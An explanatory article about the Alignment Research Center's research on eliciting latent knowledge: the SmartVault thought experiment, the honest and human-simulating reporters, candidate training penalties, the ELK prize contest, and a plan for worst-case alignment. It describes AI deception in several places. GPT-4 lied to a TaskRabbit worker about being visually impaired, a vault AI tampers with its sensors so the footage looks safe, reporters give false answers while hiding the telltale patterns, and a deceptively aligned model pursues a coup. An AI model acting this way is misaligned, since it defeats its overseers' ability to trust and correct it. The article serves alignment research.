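# The Alignment Research Center's bet on eliciting latent knowledge over empirical honesty work and corrigibility

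## What is the Alignment Research Center, and what did it bet on?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers look for ways to train AI systems to do what people intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. At the end of that year, he and his colleagues made eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) the central problem of its theoretical work. ELK means getting a trained model to report facts that its predictions depend on, including facts its overseers cannot check.

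ARC's starting point was unusual. Its staff mostly did mathematics, looking for a method that would work whatever form a model's internal reasoning took. Researchers elsewhere were measuring how often existing models say false things, and others had tried to work out what it would take for a machine to accept correction, but ARC did little of either.

### Founding, people and size

Christiano came to ARC from OpenAI, where he worked from January 2017 to January 2021 and led the team on aligning language models. He is one of the main architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC as a nonprofit for research on "intent alignment", or getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

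The theory group has always been tiny. In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. In September 2026 it listed five researchers (Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations, though visitors and outside collaborators also contribute to its papers. Its early funding was modest too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave $265,000 in March 2022. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $1.25 million. After the exchange went bankrupt, ARC said it would return the foundation's money.

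Many people who have heard of ARC know it for ARC Evals rather than its theory work. Beth Barnes, who joined from OpenAI in 2022, started this team to test what the newest models could do and whether that made them dangerous. At OpenAI's request, the team examined GPT-4 around its release in March 2023, checking whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and stay hidden on a server. In one exercise supervised by researchers, GPT-4 hired a worker through the gig platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision. The team concluded that the versions it tested did not appear able to replicate on their own. In December 2023, ARC Evals ended what it described as an incubation period at ARC and became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), leaving the theory group at ARC. METR's later measurements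 are therefore not ARC's work.

Christiano left for government a few months later, becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in April 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the institute, announced the appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Before Christiano returned to ARC, its executive director was Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI. Hilton holds a doctorate in set theory, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

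Christiano took the post back in August 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still works for the government centre one day a week, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The main dates are these:

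- April 2021: Christiano announces ARC.
- December 2021: ARC publishes its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.
- Late 2022: ARC publishes *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and its first posts on mechanistic anomaly detection.
- December 2023: ARC Evals leaves and becomes METR.
- April 2024: Christiano joins the US AI Safety Institute.
- 2025: ARC's researchers formulate the matching sampling principle.
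- 2026: ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd open the White-Box Estimation Challenge.
- August 2026: Christiano returns as executive director.

### Honesty, corrigibility and interpretability

Suppose an AI runs a city's waterworks and makes far more decisions than its overseers can follow. They might come to trust it in several ways.

Honesty means that the AI tells people what it believes. If its forecasts assume that a reservoir is contaminated, and someone asks whether the water is safe, an honest AI says no, even if every gauge reads normal.

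Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct, retrain or stop it, and to help them do so. If the engineers decide to shut the system down for a week and change its rule for dosing chlorine, a corrigible AI stops. It also tells them about a scheduled job they had forgotten, which would otherwise have kept opening valves while it was off.

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a network by examining its inner workings rather than trusting its answers. An engineer might find a pattern of activity inside the waterworks network that rises and falls with contamination, and connect an alarm to it instead of asking the AI whether the water is contaminated.

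ELK is partly an honesty problem and partly an interpretability problem. Its goal is to get truthful answers from a neural network, but ARC has come to look for a way to do this in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC now works on heuristic explanations, which are accounts of why a network behaves as it does, computed from its weights. Christiano's current description of ARC says it is developing methods for "white-box analysis of neural networks" and doesn't mention honesty.

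### What ARC means by alignment

Christiano's *AI alignment* defines the field's problem as "building machines which faithfully try to do what we want them to do". This is intent alignment, which depends on what a machine is trying to do rather than how well it does it. A waterworks AI that misjudges a storm and floods a street has made a mistake, but it may still be aligned. An AI that keeps the same street dry because a good record will also win it control of the power grid is misaligned. ARC's statement of purpose contrasts models that manipulate and deceive people with models that are helpful and honest.

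Specialists disagree about whether present systems meet the definition. Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that modern systems are not aligned with human intent, and that training them to avoid penalties may only teach them to avoid detection. Both worry more about future systems.

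A training process can go wrong in its scoring or in what the model learns from the scores. Outer alignment is the match between the score that training rewards and what people want. If the city scores its AI by the gauge readings, outer alignment fails because the AI can earn full marks by tampering with the gauges. Inner alignment is the match between the score and what the trained model pursues. Even if the score were flawless, inspectors might have visited during training only on days when the water was bad. "Keep the water clean" and "keep the inspectors away" would then have earned the same marks, and no one could tell from the training record which the model had learned.

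Deceptive alignment is the most worrying kind of inner alignment failure, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal it will pursue later. More ordinary testing does little against it, since the model's plan requires it to behave well when tested. Christiano's example in *Returning to ARC* is an AI whose goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, and which would therefore do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reinforce that goal instead of correcting it. He distinguishes this from a model that seeks only reward in its current task. That model has no long-term goal, but it too might resist control if that were the surest way to cheat without a penalty.

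A safe AI must also be competitive, meaning that it is not much more expensive, slower or less capable than an unsafe one. This requirement rules out some easy answers. An AI that had to ask an engineer before turning each valve would be fairly safe, but no city would keep it once the next town's AI ran unattended at a tenth of the cost. Researchers call the extra expense, or the loss of speed or ability, the alignment tax. When Christiano says that an alignment method "breaks down", he means that developers can no longer use it to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

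### The bet

ARC first bet on a single problem, ELK. When it released its 2021 report, ARC called ELK an open problem that it believed to be "central to alignment". ARC committed to the problem rather than to any particular approach. By late 2024 it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches the report considered, but it still gave ELK as one of the purposes of its newer mathematics.

ARC also bet on a strict standard of success. Its researchers are unsatisfied with a training method if they can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". A worst-case solution is a method for which no such story exists, however the model turns out to think. For example, one proposal is to penalise a model whenever inspectors catch it misbehaving, but the model could learn to misbehave where inspectors do not look. That possibility is enough for ARC to reject the proposal as it stands,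 even if no one has yet trained a model that does this.

The last part of ARC's bet was to work on paper before running experiments. The standard makes this possible because a story about how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it. Nobody has to build the proposal first, so a few people can test many ideas. ARC concedes that this approach may entirely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. Real networks may behave much better than the worst ones a theorist can imagine, in which case ARC has spent years guarding against networks that no one will ever train.

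ARC's preference for theoretical work was never absolute. It published experiments on small language models in 2024, and has also said that it would keep to theoretical problems until it grew more pessimistic about solving them or became large enough to branch out. Christiano now thinks that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that building it should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" left over for fundamentally new methods. On that view, ARC's approach suits a few people but would be a poor plan for the whole field.

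### What ARC left to others

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorts most current alignment research by its goal. Some researchers study how misalignment arises in training so that they can adjust the process and make a good outcome more likely. Others build monitoring and controls so that an attempted takeover would fail, and others try to detect misalignment through evaluations or less ambitious kinds of interpretability. Christiano considers all of this work valuable, but he thinks much of it could fail together, for instance if very capable models learn to game the training process however developers set it up.

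A commenter on the post disputed this picture of the field. The commenter argued that most of what developers call alignment is building more training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of scaling. Christiano replied that he counts such adjustments as attempts to shape what models learn, and that he thinks they are more likely to help than the commenter does. The disagreement matters for ARC because the case for a fallback is stronger if other methods are less likely to work.

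ARC left measuring the honesty of models in use to other groups, and testing for dangerous capabilities to METR. It has also done very little on one part of its own problem, which is what an aligned AI should be aligned to. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, mentions corrigibility in passing as one candidate, alongside deferring to the model's guess about what an idealised version of the user would want. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either. But he calls the choice of target the most neglected part of the agenda, and expects that no one will be able to test such techniques for years.

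Christiano has put numbers on ARC's current bet. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC as the most promising single "backup plan" for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he expects its next few years of work to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses, not calculations, and he made them as ARC's director in a post that was also recruiting staff. But he acknowledges one of the main arguments against the bet, which is that existing methods may be good enough in principle and a takeover may still happen because developers apply them badly. In that case, more effort on ordinary methods would do more good than a new theory.

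## Why is training an AI to answer truthfully not enough?

An AI trained to correctly answer questions that people can answer for themselves may learn to answer truthfully, or it may learn to give whatever answer people would believe. If people are right about every question in the training set, both habits produce the same answers during training. The answers differ only later, on questions people cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built ARC's report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, around this problem and tried a series of fixes, none of which satisfied them.

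### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center's example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the devices well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI to operate them.

The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the owners train another model to imitate those judgements. A search procedure then tries many sequences of actions and picks one whose forecast footage scores well, without anyone having to understand the actions.

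Searching for plans by scoring their camera footage is useful, because the best plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but it is also dangerous. A plan can end with footage of a diamond on its pedestal because it keeps the diamond safe, replaces it with a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture. The search scores only the footage, so a plan that fakes it convincingly scores as high as one that protects the diamond.

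More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might defeat any number of sensors, and the owners would be in a permanent contest with their own security system. They turn to the predictor instead. To forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense the network already contains the information the owners need.

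So the owners add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. Before the vault acts, they ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the answer is no, they reject the plan without needing to know how the theft would have worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

To train the reporter, the owners could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. People label these easy cases, and the owners hope that a reporter trained on them will also answer truthfully in hard ones. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is happening in the room, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

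To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and with probabilities attached. Given the values of a few variables, one can infer the likely values of the others. The predictor's variables might record what lies at each point in space, while a person's might include a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country.

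The owners want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and reports which human category its location falls under. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who had seen them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case? |
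|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | A diamond, with obvious signs of a trick | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after tampering nobody could notice | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only on the last row, which cannot go into the training set because nobody can label it correctly. Both have a training error of zero on everything else. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Since both reporters have the same training error, reducing error does not favour the translator.

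Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If people confidently mislabel ten cases in a million, the direct translator is marked wrong on those ten, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and keeps a perfect score. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets this problem aside. It suggests that careful labelling could make such errors rare, for instance by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and that even with perfect labels the two reporters would score equally well.

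ARC acknowledges that real neural networks do not reason with a single tidy Bayes net. But it argues that it would be odd for a training method to work on a messy network and fail on a simple one, and that realistic networks will probably do something like this kind of inference among other things. The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, which is enough to reject the method under ARC's worst-case standard. ARC does not estimate how often this would happen, and writes only that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

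ARC is also strict about what counts as a failure. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and there must be good reason to think that it knows better. Borderline cases don't count. ARC has no formal definition of "knows", but one sign it looks for is a feature of the model's calculations that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the model make better predictions. This is narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to plain questions that humans already understand. A reporter that cannot explain an exotic theft still passes if it does not claim that the diamond is in the room.

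### Better labels

ARC tests its ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. Unless the builder can show that the situation is implausible, the builder has to propose another method. Training on easy cases fails this test because it could produce a human simulator, so the builder looks for labels that a simulator would get wrong.

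One idea is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool observers. Because she knows what she did, she can label cases that would deceive any observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

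The breaker responds by proposing a better simulator, one that draws every conclusion it can from what humans know, as if a tireless observer had checked all hundred flaws. This reporter would miss the operator's trick only if the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong, so the two reporters again score equally. Later, the vault's AI finds a way to corrupt the camera's memory that depends on a fact about transistors no human knows. The simulator detects nothing suspicious in the plan and reports that the diamond is safe.

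If the problem is that people don't know enough, the builder can try to teach them. AI assistants could speed up science until people understood what the predictor had learned. Researchers have proposed ways to keep these assistants honest, for example by having them debate before a human judge or by splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

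ARC's counterexample depends on how much computation human understanding takes. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by adjusting numbers until the forecasts improved, and nobody had to understand the result. Science has to proceed through steps that people can follow, which may take far more computation. The report compares training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well take much more computation to train. To stay competitive, a solution to ELK cannot use much more computation than training the vault's AI did. Within that limit, people and their assistants may never learn some of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within the limit would pass every test and still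 miss some tampering.

The builder can then try to use gradient descent to improve people's understanding directly, through a speculative method called imitative generalisation. The method searches over possible changes to people's model of the world and picks the one that would let them predict best, with AI help. People would adopt the improved model and use it to label the data. Ideally, this would teach them about transistors without changing their idea of a diamond.

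The model that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to forecast footage very accurately and still not know how to ask it whether the diamond is safe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. We might find our own world in the code much faster than we discovered the laws of physics, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But ARC wants a solution that works even in the worst case, so it needs a procedure for recognising the match in any model.

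Ontology identification is the problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to the concepts humans use. The mismatch might resemble the one between atoms and solid objects, or an AI might predict a society's future from principles that don't involve individual people. The Alignment Research Center worries most about models whose workings are too messy to describe in either way. It credits the problem to earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment.

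Ontology identification is only part of ELK. A predictor might also train smaller models of its own or make plans, and those models and plans could contain knowledge that the reporter cannot reach. ARC could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. It started with ontology identification because it expected any solution for the more complicated predictors to build on that work.

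### Penalties on the reporter

ARC's researchers concluded that better data would probably never be enough. In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest that followed the report, they advised entrants to make the training score depend on a model's structure as well as its answers. The report does this by adding a penalty, so that training minimises

error on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

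where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Both reporters have zero error, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

#### Complexity

A direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. A penalty on complexity should then select the translator.

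A complexity penalty can favor the wrong reporter because the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the direct translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator has a fixed complexity of 1,000 units, and the translator needs 10 units for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and ours. At 40 layers, the translator's complexity is 400 units, so the penalty favors it. At 100 layers, the two tie. At 150 layers, the translator's complexity is 1,500 units, so the penalty favors the simulator, and increasing the penalty's weight, λ, only favors the simulator more.

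Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Their predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One object, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Another flickers between sizes 6 and 8.

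When someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears then and there. The human simulator reduces the predictor's forecast to block counts and works out what a human would infer from them.

The translator has to store the full pattern for every object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to store only how each object behaves, and the authors argue that its complexity grows more slowly. In the invented example, the simulator's complexity stayed fixed. Here it grows too, but the translator can still become the more complex of the two once the objects are large enough.

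The Game of Life case shows that the reversal is possible in a fully described world, but not how close any trained network is to the crossing point. The main physical illustration has layers running from solid objects down through molecules and atoms to fields, and the authors call it not particularly realistic. But they think it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks.

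#### Computation time

The builder might penalise slow reporters instead. A simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a translator could look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, finding the answer among them might also be slow.

The breaker's case is weaker this time. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and that advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger. Training favors the simulator only if the training questions are fairly easy for it. The owners would therefore need questions that are hard for a simulator but easy for a translator. Asking about an encrypted message in the footage, for example, would not separate the two, because neither could decode it. Christiano and colleagues could not say how to find enough suitable questions, but they could not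 rule it out either, and they wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

#### Reliance on late variables

A predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the finished footage is suspect. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also calculated whether the screen tears, because that determines what a person would believe. The builder therefore penalises the reporter both for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

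But sometimes the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a thief might first rig the camera perfectly, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that no human will believe the diamond was stolen, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

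#### Working with many predictors

A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the variables. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work with many predictors, and the builder can penalise it for that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. If the translator still produces a fluent translation, it has been making things up.

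The breaker's reporter avoids this problem by storing a description of the predictor it expects. It simulates a human if the predictor matches the description and gives nonsense answers otherwise, so it works with only one predictor. The description could be long, but even an enormous predictor can have a short one, just as the Game of Life has vast numbers of cells but only a few rules.

#### Inconsistency across inputs

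The builder can apply each of the penalties so far to one case at a time, but can also compare answers across many cases and look for odd patterns. In the report's example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a certain robbery and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans also include an innocent-looking step, such as reading one memory location over and over, that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the step but don't know what it does.

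About half of the plans with this step lead to footage of a safe diamond. Each time, the simulated human reasons that either the vault stopped the thief or there was tampering, and finds the two equally likely. Across all plans with this step, the human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of cases, but it does so in only 0.5%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. The false link between tampering and a successful defence therefore distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator.

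A bad reporter could learn to hide the link. It could look for sets of facts where simulation would produce a suspicious pattern, and adjust its answers to remove the pattern. To adjust them correctly, it has to find where human beliefs are wrong. Running the full predictor repeatedly to do this would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the errors well enough. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, all this cheating could still take less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was "very far from watertight", and that some consistency check might still give the translator a decisive advantage.

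#### What looked nearest to working

ARC was most hopeful about combining penalties on computation time, reliance on late variables, and inconsistency. The combination was meant to make the bad reporter carry out direct translation somewhere inside itself, because doing so saved time, and then mix the result with other tricks. ARC did not expect this reporter to be purely honest, but imitative generalisation might then separate the translation from the tricks. ARC put the chance of getting even the first part to work at under 50%. The approach that excited ARC most was vaguer and involved asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC's later work on explanations grew out of it.

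The report also describes what ARC would do if it had to control a powerful AI with little preparation. ARC would train many reporters, using different data and penalties, and reject any plan if even one of them reported tampering. The method depends on nobody having trained the reporters to raise alarms just for the sake of it. ARC thought it might plausibly work for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail with large models that do their own planning or learning.

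### The prize for new ideas

ARC opened the problem to outsiders with a contest in early 2022. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, and up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or could only be defeated with another new idea. It also gave smaller prizes to four people who had already made suggestions. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post by an entrant, described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers ARC could hire. ARC said in the rules that a major purpose was to help people learn to contribute.

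In the first round, ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives final figures of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several entries contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

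Some early proposals relied on catching the tampering from outside. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano traced them to the hopes that another sensor or experiment would expose the tampering and that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering. ARC's contest rules ask entrants to allow for worlds in which both hopes fail. In such a world, the AI may have cut off every sensor and replaced their readings with a convincing simulation, using steps unlike any a person has seen before.

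Many of the later entries tried to expose the human simulator. One family rewarded reporters whose answers changed with the predictor's internal state. A diamond in the vault and a perfect forgery look the same on camera, so a simulator gives the same answer in both cases while a translator does not. ARC's counterexample was a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among explanations that fit the footage, so its answers vary without depending on whether the diamond is there.

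A second group of proposals involved checking a reporter for signs that it contained a model of human beliefs, for example by testing how easily it could be adapted to predict what people would do. ARC replied that a reporter with such a model could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to another task.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, perhaps one that had to guess the predictor's internal state, since true answers ought to carry a lot of information. But the reporter could encode information in its choice of words and still give false answers. Some entries blocked this by allowing only a few answers and checking that they were consistent with each other. The reporter could then encode information in its answers about facts that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center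 thought this counterexample relied on a substantial extra assumption about the world, and it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make such an assumption.

Another group of proposals relied on smoothness. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera never records it moving. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly reports that all is well, although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. A penalty on sudden changes would detect the human simulator if similar events always had similar representations inside the predictor, but they might not. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the sentence but makes it describe a very different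 situation.

Some proposals train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for honesty to be the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center noted that many machine-learning researchers hope this will work. The approach fails if a predictor develops a completely new way of forecasting alongside the old one. The reporter then needs a second translator built from scratch, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be easier. If so, the reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's latent knowledge.

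Another idea was to let the predictor use a model of human reasoning for part of its work, so that describing the situation accurately would help it. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes a false scene containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The human model then does that calculation without getting any information about the diamond.

Most of these replies assume that simulation can take less computation than translation by any margin, which ARC's rules allow. The breaker can therefore always add scrambling, a code or a disguise to the simulator and still keep it less demanding than the translator. Showing that the margin has a limit would defeat many of the counterexamples at once. No entrant managed that, but ARC has not shown that real networks have such a margin either. ARC also judged the entries itself, and its researchers admitted to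 many fuzzy judgement calls. One entrant argued in the comments that ARC had never found a counterexample to his proposal. The reply was that he had left out details on which the answer depended.

When a reader asked what ARC now thought of the problem, Mark Xu answered that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick, but had not uncovered a fundamental obstacle. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance that a full worst-case solution was possible. Christiano had put it at perhaps 50% in the report. Xu did not expect ARC to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a basic reason why the original was impossible. Another commenter thought this was a mistake, arguing that data alone can never determine what a model has learned, so any solution must rely on assumptions about the model's structure. The commenter said ARC had ruled out such assumptions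 by asking for a method that works on every model.

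## Why did ARC treat this problem as the bottleneck?

At the end of 2021, ARC had no method for ELK that survived ARC's own counterexamples. It kept working on the problem because it thought most other problems in alignment were easier or could wait. ARC announced its report as part of a "plan for solving alignment in the worst case". It argued that people need ELK because overseers who can't find out whether a plan leaves anyone alive can't safely choose between plans. It also argued, much less convincingly, that ELK would be nearly enough, because ARC had ideas for the rest of the work and they looked less difficult.

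### The cake-making AI

Christiano and colleagues explain their plan with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI were to have it make cakes. The AI, Cakey, makes a cake, gets a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious it is, and learns to do whatever raises the score. For a long time that means making better cakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake 10 forever.

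Refusing to build Cakey would not satisfy ARC, since somebody else might build it. Cakey is what ARC calls an unaligned benchmark, a dangerous system whose abilities a safe one has to match. ARC wants the skills and knowledge Cakey would have gained from its training, without ever training an AI to care about cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
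2. Use ELK to connect whatever model of the world those instructions contain to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have people with AI assistants use that knowledge to score predicted futures. They would check that humans are safe and still have their options open, and leave harder judgements to their future selves.
4. Train a model to imitate the scores, and use it to reward a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

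Cakes could be replaced by any other goal that depends on consequences, such as a company's profits.

### Learning what the agent knows

The search for instructions uses imitative generalisation, which ARC also tried for the SmartVault's labels. Here the search covers both instructions people could follow and changes to their model of the world. Testing every candidate on real people would take far too long, so a network learns to predict how a person with AI assistants would perform after adopting each one.

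The search also takes account of how plausible people find a candidate. Written roughly as a formula, it looks for the candidate z with the highest value of

log P(the data, as predicted by a person using z) + log P(z),

where P(z) is the probability people would give z before seeing the data. Suppose one theory of baking gets −100 on the first term and −20 on the second, for a total of −120. A rival predicts the results better and gets −90, but people find it far-fetched and give it −40. Its total is −130, so the search picks the more plausible theory. The aim is to combine the power of gradient descent with people's sense of what is reasonable.

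Christiano came to ELK through this method. He worried that gradient descent would produce a competent agent with goals of its own, and he hoped to avoid this by learning what such an agent would know instead of training the agent itself. But people might not be able to use that knowledge. An agent that cares only about something simple in its own terms, such as what its sensors show, has no reason to represent the world in human concepts. People could have its entire model of the world and still not know whether an action it proposed was dangerous.

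In the cake plan, the most helpful instructions might be "run this physics simulation". A person could follow them and get excellent cakes without learning anything about what else would happen. After looking for problems in each of the four steps, Christiano and colleagues concluded that ELK "contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan". They also thought that narrow elicitation, a modest version of ELK, would be enough, because the people scoring futures would ask mundane questions, such as whether the humans on camera are real.

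### Why debate and amplification were not enough

Researchers already had several proposals for supervising an AI that knows more than its overseers. In debate, two AIs argue for competing answers and a person judges between them. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of an AI assistant, a new assistant learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. In recursive reward modelling, previously trained AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable AI. All three try to break judgements that are too hard for people into smaller, manageable ones.

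Christiano had studied the weaknesses of debate and amplification, and he thought the most serious ones would remain even if everything else about the methods worked. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the same objection to these methods as to AI-assisted science for the SmartVault, which is that people may need far more computation than gradient descent to learn the same things. A debater can't use the predictor's knowledge to convince a judge if turning it into an argument takes too much computation.

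In a written discussion in December 2022, Christiano illustrated the remaining problem with a network that has two outputs, one that proposes plans and one that supervises them, both with access to the same data. He said his own work was about cases where the planning side has implicit knowledge about the world or a plan's consequences that the supervising side doesn't use when it answers questions.

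Debate could still be useful in ARC's plan, which relies on assisted humans throughout. For example, two AIs could debate which of two futures is better. Each would eventually have to support its claims about what will happen, and ARC imagined them doing so by using ELK to question the predictor.

ARC's objection to debate claims only that it is plausible that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people doing science could not learn with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues concede that somebody might show otherwise, which would defeat the counterexample. They also mention that developers might need opaque networks only for narrow subjects, such as how proteins fold, while the AIs that make broad plans remain understandable. ARC did not rely on this possibility because it wanted a method that would work even if the most useful models were both broad and incomprehensible.

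### Deceptive alignment and learned optimisers

If the cake plan worked, it would produce a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, but it would not ensure that the AI trained on this reward tried to maximise it. Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey might be deceptively aligned and seek power once deployed. The report acknowledges that this could happen even if people carried out every step perfectly.

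ARC still expected progress on ELK to help with deceptive AI, because the two problems are similar. An honest AI and a deceptive one can get the same training score, just as the two reporters can, so in both cases developers need a way to favour the honest model that doesn't depend on the score. Imitative generalisation might also let people learn what a deceptive agent knows without creating the agent.

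This is a reasonable analogy, but ARC had no penalty that worked for the simpler of the two problems. Deception may also be harder to deal with. A human simulator gives wrong answers because it reasons like a poorly informed person. A powerful model that plans how to get a low training error may also recognize inputs that could not have come from the training set, and may behave quite differently on them.

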